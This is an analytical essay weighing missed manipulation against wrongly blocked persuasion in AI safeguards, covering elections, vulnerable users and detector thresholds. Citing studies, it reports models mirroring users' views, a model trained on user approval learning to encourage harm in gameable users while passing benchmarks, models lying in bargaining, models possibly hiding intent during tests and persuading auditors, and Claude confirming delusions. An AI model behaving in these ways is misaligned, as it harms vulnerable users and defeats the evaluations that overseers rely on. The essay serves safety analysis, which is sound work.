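A widely used assistant that mirrors its users' opinions may make a divided electorate more certain of its views while barely changing the vote. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued with 13 assistants about 38 topics, including abortion and gun rights. The assistants mirrored the user's side at a median rate of 50% when users asked directly for an opinion and 79% when they argued a case.

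In a close election, a slight lean in ordinary summaries could therefore be worse to miss than sycophancy, even though it barely affects any single reader. A company also can't count on readers to correct for the lean. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites an experiment in which politically biased models moved people's opinions towards the model's side, even when that went against their own party, and recognising the bias gave them little protection.

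### A correction that nobody receives

Wrongly blocking persuasion can also change an election, by the same arithmetic. Suppose that 5% of the 400,000 people who consult the assistant plan to vote for B only because they believe a false rumour about A, and that accurate evidence would persuade one in five of these 20,000 people, or 4,000, to return to A. *Just the Facts* reports an effect close to this among firm believers in conspiracy theories, though a rumour about a candidate might be easier or harder to dislodge.

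A safeguard that blocks all political persuasion then leaves B with 4,000 votes that would have gone to A. This shifts the margin by 8,000 votes, the same as in the example of missed manipulation. If A would have won by 5,000 with the corrections, B wins by 3,000 without them.

A filter that wrongly blocked one correction in ten at random would change the margin by only 800 votes. But a ban applies to every conversation, so its errors are systematic. It helps whichever candidate benefits from the more successful lie, even though it may look neutral because it treats both candidates alike.

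Which error is worse can also change within days. In late October 2026, AFP's fact-checkers debunked a video, probably altered with AI, that accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct. Three AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the allegation when the monitoring organisation NewsGuard tested them. After the debunking spread, AFP found the tools citing professional fact-checkers. Blocking answers about the video would at first have stopped the tools from spreading a falsehood, but would later have stopped them from correcting it.

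More users may also attract more manipulation. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write online material so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. They have more reason to do this when a chatbot has a larger audience, so the share of replies that are manipulative could rise with the number of users. This is one of the few ways that growth alone would increase the share of total harm that comes from misses, but the size of the effect is unknown.

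### Errors that last

The total harm from an error also depends on how long it continues:

Total harm = people affected × harm per person per day × days until someone fixes it

If people notice the error, a larger audience can shorten how long a company takes to investigate it. Suppose the company investigates after 1,000 complaints, and one affected user in 100,000 complains each day. If the error affects 100 million users, the company investigates after a day, and if it affects a billion, after about two and a half hours. Either way, the error has done 100 million person-days of harm by then.

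If nobody notices, the larger service does ten times as much harm every day. Real companies fall in between, because a large one expects more complaints and needs more of them before it worries. OpenAI discovered its flattery problem within days, and users would also quickly notice an assistant that openly refuses to discuss smoking. A slight political lean, or stop-smoking advice that a safeguard has weakened without users knowing, could continue for years. Growth therefore matters most for errors that users can't see, which can be of either kind.

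### What makes a model persuasive

A more persuasive model could change the cost of each error, so it matters what makes models persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. In the main groups, they instructed the model to win the person over to a particular position. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation and compared the results with a control group.

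| Change to the model | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Open models, with a second model picking the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

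The two versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so how a developer trains a model can matter more than its size. Selecting the most persuasive replies also raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models don't prevent someone from building their own persuasive model.

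Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the changes that increased persuasion tended to make those claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also cut the share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points.

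Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of methods made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with study averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures suggests that a maximally persuasive model makes roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. A safeguard that lets such a conversation through therefore exposes the user to about seven times as many falsehoods as in an average conversation, while one that blocks it withholds more than three times as much accurate information.

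The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Developers might therefore be able to remove many of the falsehoods without weakening legitimate persuasion much. Costello and colleagues got roughly this result when they instructed GPT-4o to be accurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

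*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled, motivated people, including elite debaters. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The first three experiments concerned British policy issues. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

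| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The rises are relative to a non-political conversation. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. Their row uses the AI's result from the same experiment, so the two figures in that row add up to slightly more than those in the other rows.

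The AI's advantage appears to come from the amount it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This makes the technique criterion less useful. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so a filter for verbal pressure might flag the humans but not the AI. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

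In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, so we can't infer from a 13-point rise in agreement with a policy that 13% of votes would change.

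The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A misleading conversation in the week before an election could therefore matter far more than the same conversation months earlier. Nobody yet knows whether talking to an assistant every day would sustain the effect or increase it.

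These experiments probably overstate how much ordinary assistants influence their users. Researchers paid the participants and told the models to persuade them. The typical conversation in the policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people will discuss housing policy with a chatbot for that long outside a study.

### Does greater persuasiveness make misses worse?

A more persuasive model can do more harm when a safeguard misses manipulation, but it can also do more good, so wrongly blocking it loses more. For example, the money for Save the Children was raised by giving people concrete information about what a donation achieves. The experiments measured opinions and small donations, but none tracked how people fared after a more capable model manipulated or helped them, so there is no evidence about final outcomes for either side.

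Many wrong flags block recipes, travel plans and other replies that were never meant to persuade, and blocking those does no more harm when the model is more persuasive. The ratio of harm between a miss and a wrong flag would stay the same if greater capability doubled the harm from every error, but it doesn't. In the earlier coaching example, blocking a coaching reply does 100 units of harm and accounts for 2% of wrong flags, so the average wrong flag does about three units. If a miss does 60 units, it is about 20 times as bad as the average wrong flag.

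If persuasion becomes twice as powerful, a miss does 120 units of harm and blocked coaching does 200, but a blocked recipe still does one. The average harm from a wrong flag rises to about five units, which makes a miss about 24 times as bad. That is just above GPT-4.1's break-even ratio of 23.5, so the model becomes worth using. If coaching made up 10% of wrong flags, the ratio would rise only from 5.5 to 5.7. Greater persuasiveness therefore favours stricter safeguards, but only slightly if they often block useful persuasion.

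The calculation also assumes that the safeguard's error rates stay the same. More capable models won't necessarily make better judges, as GPT-5.4's mixed results showed.

Blocking only one side's arguments becomes more dangerous as models become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when rival campaigns rely on the same few models, the companies behind those models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A safeguard that wrongly treats one party's arguments as manipulation would have this effect even if nobody intended it, because its errors would all hurt the same side, as in the election example.

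The loss from blocking also depends on what people would hear instead. Much political advocacy is selective or misleading, so blocking an accurate assistant may leave voters with something worse. They may be better off if the blocked assistant was inaccurate.

### Does a manipulative model manipulate everywhere?

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a reason to doubt that reserving a company's strictest safeguards for the most manipulative models would work. The researchers ran six models through 13,590 simulated scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, selling a product and sorting someone's email.

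They ranked the models separately in five of the settings by how much each one manipulated. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in sales. Across the ten pairs of settings, the correlation between rankings averaged 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. Four of the ten correlations were negative.

With only six models, any single correlation is very uncertain. None of the settings had a human target, and they measured different things. In sales, the score was the share of a buyer's factual questions that the model answered misleadingly or falsely. In the debate, it was how often AI jurors moved towards a false claim. In a game about shared resources, it was how much the model kept for itself. Some of these measures are closer to persuasive skill or selfishness than to manipulation as defined here, so part of the disagreement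 may come from the scoring.

Even so, a low manipulation score in one setting is weak evidence of safety in another. A shop should test a model on sales, and a company that sets a capability threshold for manipulation should use more than one test. A model's instructions also matter. According to the poster version of *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, none of the six models lied in the bargaining game when the instructions prohibited manipulation, but they lied in 30% to 59% of cases when the instructions permitted it.

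### Is intent easier to establish in a capable model?

Asking whether a system intends anything makes more sense for a model that can plan several steps ahead than for a keyword filter, and the bargaining game offers some evidence for this. Zaman and colleagues in effect tested for intent by using a penalty to change what lying achieved. As the penalty rose, five models that reason before answering lied much less, while Llama 3.3, the only one that doesn't, hardly changed. The five models' lies seem to have depended on what lying would gain.

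This supports the intent criterion only modestly. Zaman and colleagues make no claim about what their models intend, the models bargained with copies of themselves, and Llama may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to capability.

Greater capability could also help a model hide its intent. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. It may also be able to persuade its auditors to drop their suspicions, a risk that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. But none of these experiments compared how well weaker and stronger models conceal their aims, so the argument is plausible but lacks direct evidence. The models that stopped lying when told not to manipulate may have been following the instruction sincerely or responding to a sign that someone was checking, and their answers would look the same in either case.

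Failing an intent test is still useful evidence against a capable model, but passing one is weaker evidence in its favour, because the models best able to hide an intention may also be the ones for which it makes most sense to ask about intent.

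## Which error is worse for vulnerable users?

The average harm per error doesn't show how much the harm differs between users. An assistant that tells people to trust their instincts does most of them little harm, but it could seriously harm someone having a manic episode.

For a safeguard's purposes, people are vulnerable when a condition makes them easier to influence, less able to judge an assistant's advice, or more likely to be badly hurt by bad advice. Childhood and chronic illness last for years, bereavement or a psychotic episode may pass, and isolation can be lasting or temporary. Dependence on an assistant develops through using it. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility to manipulative replies varied with their framing, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Susceptibility is therefore not necessarily fixed, and a company's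 list of vulnerable accounts may soon be out of date.

### Why both errors cost more

Someone in crisis is less likely to notice manipulation and may be unable to undo the damage, so failing to detect it does more harm. But the same person may urgently need persuading to get help, and may have nobody else to do it. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a US government study in which 18.1% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no treatment. An assistant could be the only one pressing an untreated teenager to tell an adult. Allan Brooks likewise needed Gemini to contradict him, as well as protection from ChatGPT's agreement.

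Assistants may avoid being direct with vulnerable users even without a safeguard. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models with information about a user's emotional state often avoided taking a position, rephrased what the user had said or changed the subject. Such replies can look thoughtful but omit criticism the user needs. A filter that penalises persuasion would make them more common.

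Vulnerable people also differ in what they need. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations with deluded users and matched conversations with users who were only distressed. When a model had accepted the user's premises for at least four turns in a row, its score for safety interventions was 0.60 with distressed users but 0.24 with deluded ones. The correlations behind this are moderate, but the difference is plausible. A widow who says her husband has died is right, so an assistant can accept what she says and still steer her towards support. An assistant that accepts that the neighbours are broadcasting someone's thoughts can't easily go on to suggest a doctor.

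### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Training can direct a model's worst behaviour at the people least able to resist it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, talk to users played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model towards the approved replies and away from the others, and repeated the process over several rounds.

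The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by making only a small minority of users gameable. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model also targeted these users when their descriptions did not reveal that they were gullible.

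A simplified reward shows why. Suppose that a good reply earns +1 from most users but −1 from the gameable 2%, and that a harmful reply earns the reverse. A model that always behaves well averages 0.96, and one that always behaves badly averages −0.96. A model that behaves badly only with the 2% averages 1. That is only 0.04 more than good behaviour earns, but the reward doesn't penalise the model for targeting those users.

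Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. This is partly because vulnerable users make up so little of the sample. If a model harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else, 98% of its conversations in a perfectly representative test would still be fine. The benchmarks also weren't representative, because their generic questions lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. To detect the harm, a tester would have to write conversations for vulnerable users and report those results separately.

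The researchers tried two main fixes. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the model was safer. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filter helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling. This is a particular weakness of filters used in training, because the model earns reward for whatever manipulation they miss.

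An intent test that relied on the model's written reasoning would also have had trouble, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment used no real people, and its largest model, Google's Gemma-2 27B, was small by commercial standards. It shows that training on user approval can teach a model to target vulnerable users, but not how often this happens. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 later confirmed that adding users' ratings to training can make a commercial model more flattering. But OpenAI described a model that flattered users in general, not one that singled out vulnerable users.

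### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from Anthropic, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. This is broader than manipulation, since users often asked Claude to decide for them.

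A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion and on conditions that might make the harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability. The approximate rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the classifier rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
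|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

In cases of severe belief distortion, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Some users described coincidences and technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

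These rates are rough. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Distortion was more common when users were more vulnerable, more attached to Claude, more dependent on it or more inclined to treat it as an authority. Attachment and deference to Claude were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm to the user. But the same model rated both the user's condition and Claude's behaviour from the same transcript, so some of the association may come from the rating. Single conversations also cannot show whether the vulnerability came before the distortion.

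The rates are also a reason not to restrict every conversation with a vulnerable person. Severe vulnerability was about four times as common as severe distortion of beliefs. Even if every case of severe distortion had involved a severely vulnerable user, about three in four conversations with such users would have contained no severe distortion.

Users' ratings were a poor warning signal. As with flattery, people who don't recognise the harm have no reason to complain. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. But it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them.

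Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. At least on these artificial prompts, Anthropic's training signal was therefore less dangerous than raw approval would be, but it did not correct the problem.

### How many people are at risk?

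In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, and by June 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to Mills Rodrigo. The last column assumes the rates stayed the same.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
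| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, so adding their sizes would count some people more than once. Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering Mental Health Crises* gives a figure of 2.4 million for suicidal thoughts, but that is twice what OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning implies. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

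OpenAI's more recent figures measure how ChatGPT responds rather than how many people need help. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI ran these tests itself. If the result holds in real use, it reduces misses without requiring anyone to decide who is vulnerable.

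### One threshold or two?

Suppose a company screens 100,000 replies, 90,000 to ordinary users and 10,000 to vulnerable ones, and 1% of the replies in each group are manipulative. For an ordinary user, a missed manipulative reply does 20 units of harm and a wrongly blocked reply does one. For a vulnerable user, the figures are 400 and two. The company's detector has three settings. All these numbers are invented.

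| Setting | Misses | Wrong flags | Cost, ordinary users | Cost, vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 40% | 4% | 10,764 | 16,792 | 27,556 |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 12,510 | 9,980 | 22,490 |
| Sensitive | 10% | 20% | 19,620 | 7,960 | 27,580 |

If everyone must have the same setting, the middle one gives the lowest total, at 22,490 units, though it is not the best for either group. Using the relaxed setting for ordinary users and the sensitive one for vulnerable users lowers the total by about 17%, to 18,724.

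A stricter threshold helps vulnerable users only if vulnerability increases the harm from a miss much more than the harm from a wrong block. If both errors harmed a vulnerable user 20 times as much as an ordinary one, a miss would be 20 times as harmful as a wrong block for both groups, and the relaxed setting would be best for both. A stricter threshold would then increase the total harm to vulnerable users, so the company would need a more accurate detector to reduce it.

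No experiment has compared the harm from missed manipulation with the harm from wrongly blocked replies in the same vulnerable people, and which is worse probably depends on what the assistant is trying to do. For someone losing touch with reality, letting an assistant confirm a delusion is probably much worse than wrongly blocking a compliment. For someone who is suicidal, blocking a forceful plea to call a helpline could be worse than allowing a reply that presses a little too hard. Sharma and colleagues generally want assistants to leave decisions to users, but make an exception for acute crises, where respecting autonomy could delay help. Safeguards for vulnerable people should therefore be stricter about agreement and more permissive about persuasion towards help, which a single threshold for "influence" can't achieve.

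### Mistakes about who is vulnerable

Separate thresholds also require the company to know which users are vulnerable. Suppose it recognises 80% of the vulnerable users in the example and wrongly treats 10% of ordinary users as vulnerable. The total cost rises from 18,724 to about 21,380, which eliminates most of the saving. If it recognises fewer than about two-thirds of the vulnerable users, giving everyone the middle setting would result in a lower total cost.

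When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it flags someone. OpenAI estimates that 150 people in 100,000 show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag adds a helpline number to the reply, but not if it sends a message to the user's parents.

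Assistants can misjudge a user's age badly, even though age is easier to define than distress. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could recognise a 17-year-old's writing when the other possible authors were 28 and 45. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 trials. GPT-4o was right in 8 of 42 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42, both worse than random guessing. The models tended to read formal, cautious phrasing as a sign of an older writer. All the trials used one teenager's answer, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models make this mistake. A detector that made the same mistake would be most likely to miss teenagers who write like adults.

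Speech isn't a dependable alternative for estimating age. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to models that process audio. The models judged the speaker to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT estimates a user's age from the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, their patterns of use and the age they give. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for under-18s. Adults can remove these by sending a selfie or, in some countries, a government ID to a company called Persona. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days and OpenAI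 never receives them. Neither document gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many adults the system restricts or how many teenagers it misses.

Restricting adults by mistake causes problems even when they can appeal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users minded the extra step less than having to hand over more personal information because a chatbot had misjudged their age. Those who refuse stay in the version for teenagers, which limits depictions of self-harm, among other things. An adult who refuses for privacy reasons could therefore get a more guarded answer when they want to talk about their own past self-harm.

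Knowing a user's age doesn't guarantee protection either. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with alerts for parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no alerts arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that some of these conversations lasted an hour.

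OpenAI disputes the test. It told Geo News that the links and alerts can take hours to become active, and that most of the testing may have ended before then (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The test therefore doesn't establish how often alerts fail on long-established accounts, but under either explanation, alerts could miss a teenager whose crisis begins soon after a parent sets up the link.

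### Uniform or tailored protection?

Uniform protection avoids these identification errors. It also covers people who don't look vulnerable, such as Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, and it doesn't require a company to keep a record of who is depressed, lonely or 15 years old. If protections applied only to vulnerable users, people who discovered that mentioning depression brings restrictions might stop mentioning it, which would make them harder to help.

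Giving the assistant information about a user's vulnerability can also be dangerous. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that a model that understands someone's emotional weaknesses could use them to persuade that person more effectively. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, cues about who was gameable allowed the model to harm some users and spare the rest. A company could reduce this risk by giving a vulnerability flag to the safeguard but not to a model trained on users' approval, though the model might still pick up the same cues from the conversation.

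The argument for tailoring is that treating all users alike isn't neutral. In the threshold example, the uniform setting was too strict for ordinary users and too lax for vulnerable ones. Making it strict enough for vulnerable users would have wrongly flagged 17,820 replies to ordinary users, five times as many as under the relaxed setting.

Uniform rules are better for behaviour that has almost no legitimate use. Hardly anyone benefits when an assistant confirms a persecution fantasy or tries to make them feel guilty for saying goodbye, so a ban takes little away from users and doesn't require identifying who is vulnerable. Tailoring rules to the user is more useful for behaviour that helps or pleases some people and harms others, such as frightening health warnings and romantic role play.

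Safeguards can also be tailored to the current conversation instead of to a permanent label. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a conversation calls for an age estimate and makes one only if it does. This reduces how often a company has to guess someone's age, but the system will miss a child if it wrongly decides that no estimate is needed.

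A company's protection also need not depend entirely on recognising vulnerable users. In the threshold example, suppose that the company recognises only 60% of them and wrongly picks out 10% of ordinary users. If it gives the sensitive setting to everyone it picks out and the relaxed setting to everyone else, the total loss would be about 23,140 units, more than under the uniform policy. If it gives everyone else the middle setting instead, the total would be about 21,990, slightly less than under the uniform policy. The vulnerable users it misses would then be no worse off than under the uniform policy.

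## Which combination of criteria and which response avoid the costliest errors?

A company can set a different threshold for each user, but no threshold will make a detector catch something it doesn't measure. For example, a test for intent will miss a sycophantic model that nobody designed to flatter. Combining several criteria can catch such cases, but it can also cause more false alarms, depending on how many criteria must be met before the safeguard acts.

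### How many criteria should agree?

Suppose three criteria have these invented error rates:

| Criterion | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Incentive | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Effect | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Intent is hard to establish, so a test that requires it misses most manipulation but seldom flags anything innocent. The incentive test misses less manipulation but also flags systems that never act on the incentive.

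If the criteria's errors are independent, we can multiply their individual rates to get the combined rates. A safeguard that acts when a case meets any criterion misses manipulation only when all three criteria miss it, or in 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 3.6% of manipulative cases. But it also clears a legitimate case only when all three do, or in 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 58.3% of legitimate cases, and wrongly flags the other 41.7%. The next table applies this rule and two others to 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are manipulative.

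| Act when a case meets | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Manipulation caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 0.036 | 0.417 | 964 | 41,273 |
| At least two | 0.288 | 0.052 | 712 | 5,168 |
| All three | 0.776 | 0.001 | 224 | 89 |

Requiring all three criteria, which resembles the EU's cumulative test for banned manipulation, almost never blocks anything legitimate but misses more than three-quarters of the manipulation. Requiring only two catches 488 more cases, with about 10 more wrong flags for each extra case caught. Requiring any one catches another 252, with about 143 more wrong flags for each. If a flag leads to a block, the two-criteria rule is therefore the best of these when a miss is between 10 and 143 times as bad as a wrong block. It also has slightly fewer misses than the effect test alone and about a third as many wrong flags.

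The three criteria aren't equally informative, but counting votes treats them as if they were. In this example, a positive intent test is 20 times as likely for a manipulative case as for a legitimate one, while a positive incentive test is less than three times as likely. A company could also act when a case meets only the intent criterion. That would catch 24 more manipulative cases and wrongly flag 1,178 more legitimate ones, or 49 for each extra catch, so it would be worthwhile if a miss were more than 49 times as bad as a wrong block.

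### When the criteria make the same mistakes

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. If the errors instead overlap as much as possible, the tests all fail on the same difficult cases.

| Act when a case meets | Misses: independent | Misses: overlapping | False alarms: independent | False alarms: overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 3.6% | 20% | 41.7% | 30% |
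| At least two | 28.8% | 30% | 5.2% | 15% |
| All three | 77.6% | 60% | 0.1% | 2% |

Each rule now performs exactly like one of the tests used alone, so combining the tests adds no accuracy. Acting when any one criterion is met is the same as using the incentive test, requiring two is the same as using the effect test, and requiring all three is the same as using the intent test.

Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but false alarms are likely to overlap because all three tests rely on features that effective help shares with manipulation. A good counsellor sets out to change people, succeeds, and may earn a reward for it, so all three tests are likely to be wrong about the same counsellor. Misses may overlap less. An incentive test can catch flattery that nobody intended, and an intent test can catch a dishonest sales instruction unrelated to the model's training.

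A company can check whether its tests make the same errors by running them all on the same labelled cases and counting how often they fail together. Each test's accuracy alone doesn't show this.

### Running the five cases

The five hypothetical cases from the start show the same problem in detail. The table is based on four assumptions: the effect test counts only harmful change, the companion app's users are worse off for staying, the stop-smoking coach is rewarded when users quit, and the assistant arguing against a conspiracy belief is not rewarded for changing minds.

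| Case | Criteria met | Any criterion | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that uses guilt | Intent, incentive, effect | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Stop-smoking coach | Intent, incentive | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Cleared |
| Assistant correcting a conspiracy belief | Intent | Wrongly flagged | Cleared | Cleared |
| Shopping assistant with a covert sales goal | Intent, incentive | Caught | Caught | Missed |
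| Summaries that lean | Effect, if the lean counts as harm | Flagged, if the lean counts as harm | Let through | Let through |

If the effect test instead counts any change in the user, the coach meets all three criteria, and even the most cautious rule blocks it. The assistant correcting a conspiracy belief then meets two. Adding criteria does not protect legitimate persuasion if they all effectively test whether the system changes people.

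Even if only harmful change counts, the coach and the shopping assistant get identical results. Both aim to influence the user, both have an incentive to do it, and neither has done any harm. No rule based on these three criteria can treat them differently, however many it requires or however it weights them. The two cases differ because the smoker asked for the pressure and knows its purpose, while the shopper doesn't know there is a sales goal.

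A better rule would therefore include a test for openness, which is whether the user knows what the system is trying to do and asked for it. Clearly passing this test would exempt the coach, while failing it would count against the shopping assistant. The company would have to limit this exemption, because a sentence in the terms of service isn't a request from the user. The exemption also shouldn't entitle someone in a delusional crisis to agreement just because they ask for it.

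### Why technique and effect need separate checks

The three-criteria example leaves out technique, the criterion live filters depend on most. Akbulut and colleagues tested how well technique predicts effect in nine experiments on public policy, investments and health. The experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again.

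The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model that had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. The third read cards with one-sided arguments. Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition, investing a bonus payment in the strategy they had chosen, or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which kept the experiments from doing real damage.

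In the policy experiments, a language-model judge searched the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Both models strengthened people's views and got them to sign petitions more often than the cards did, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other.

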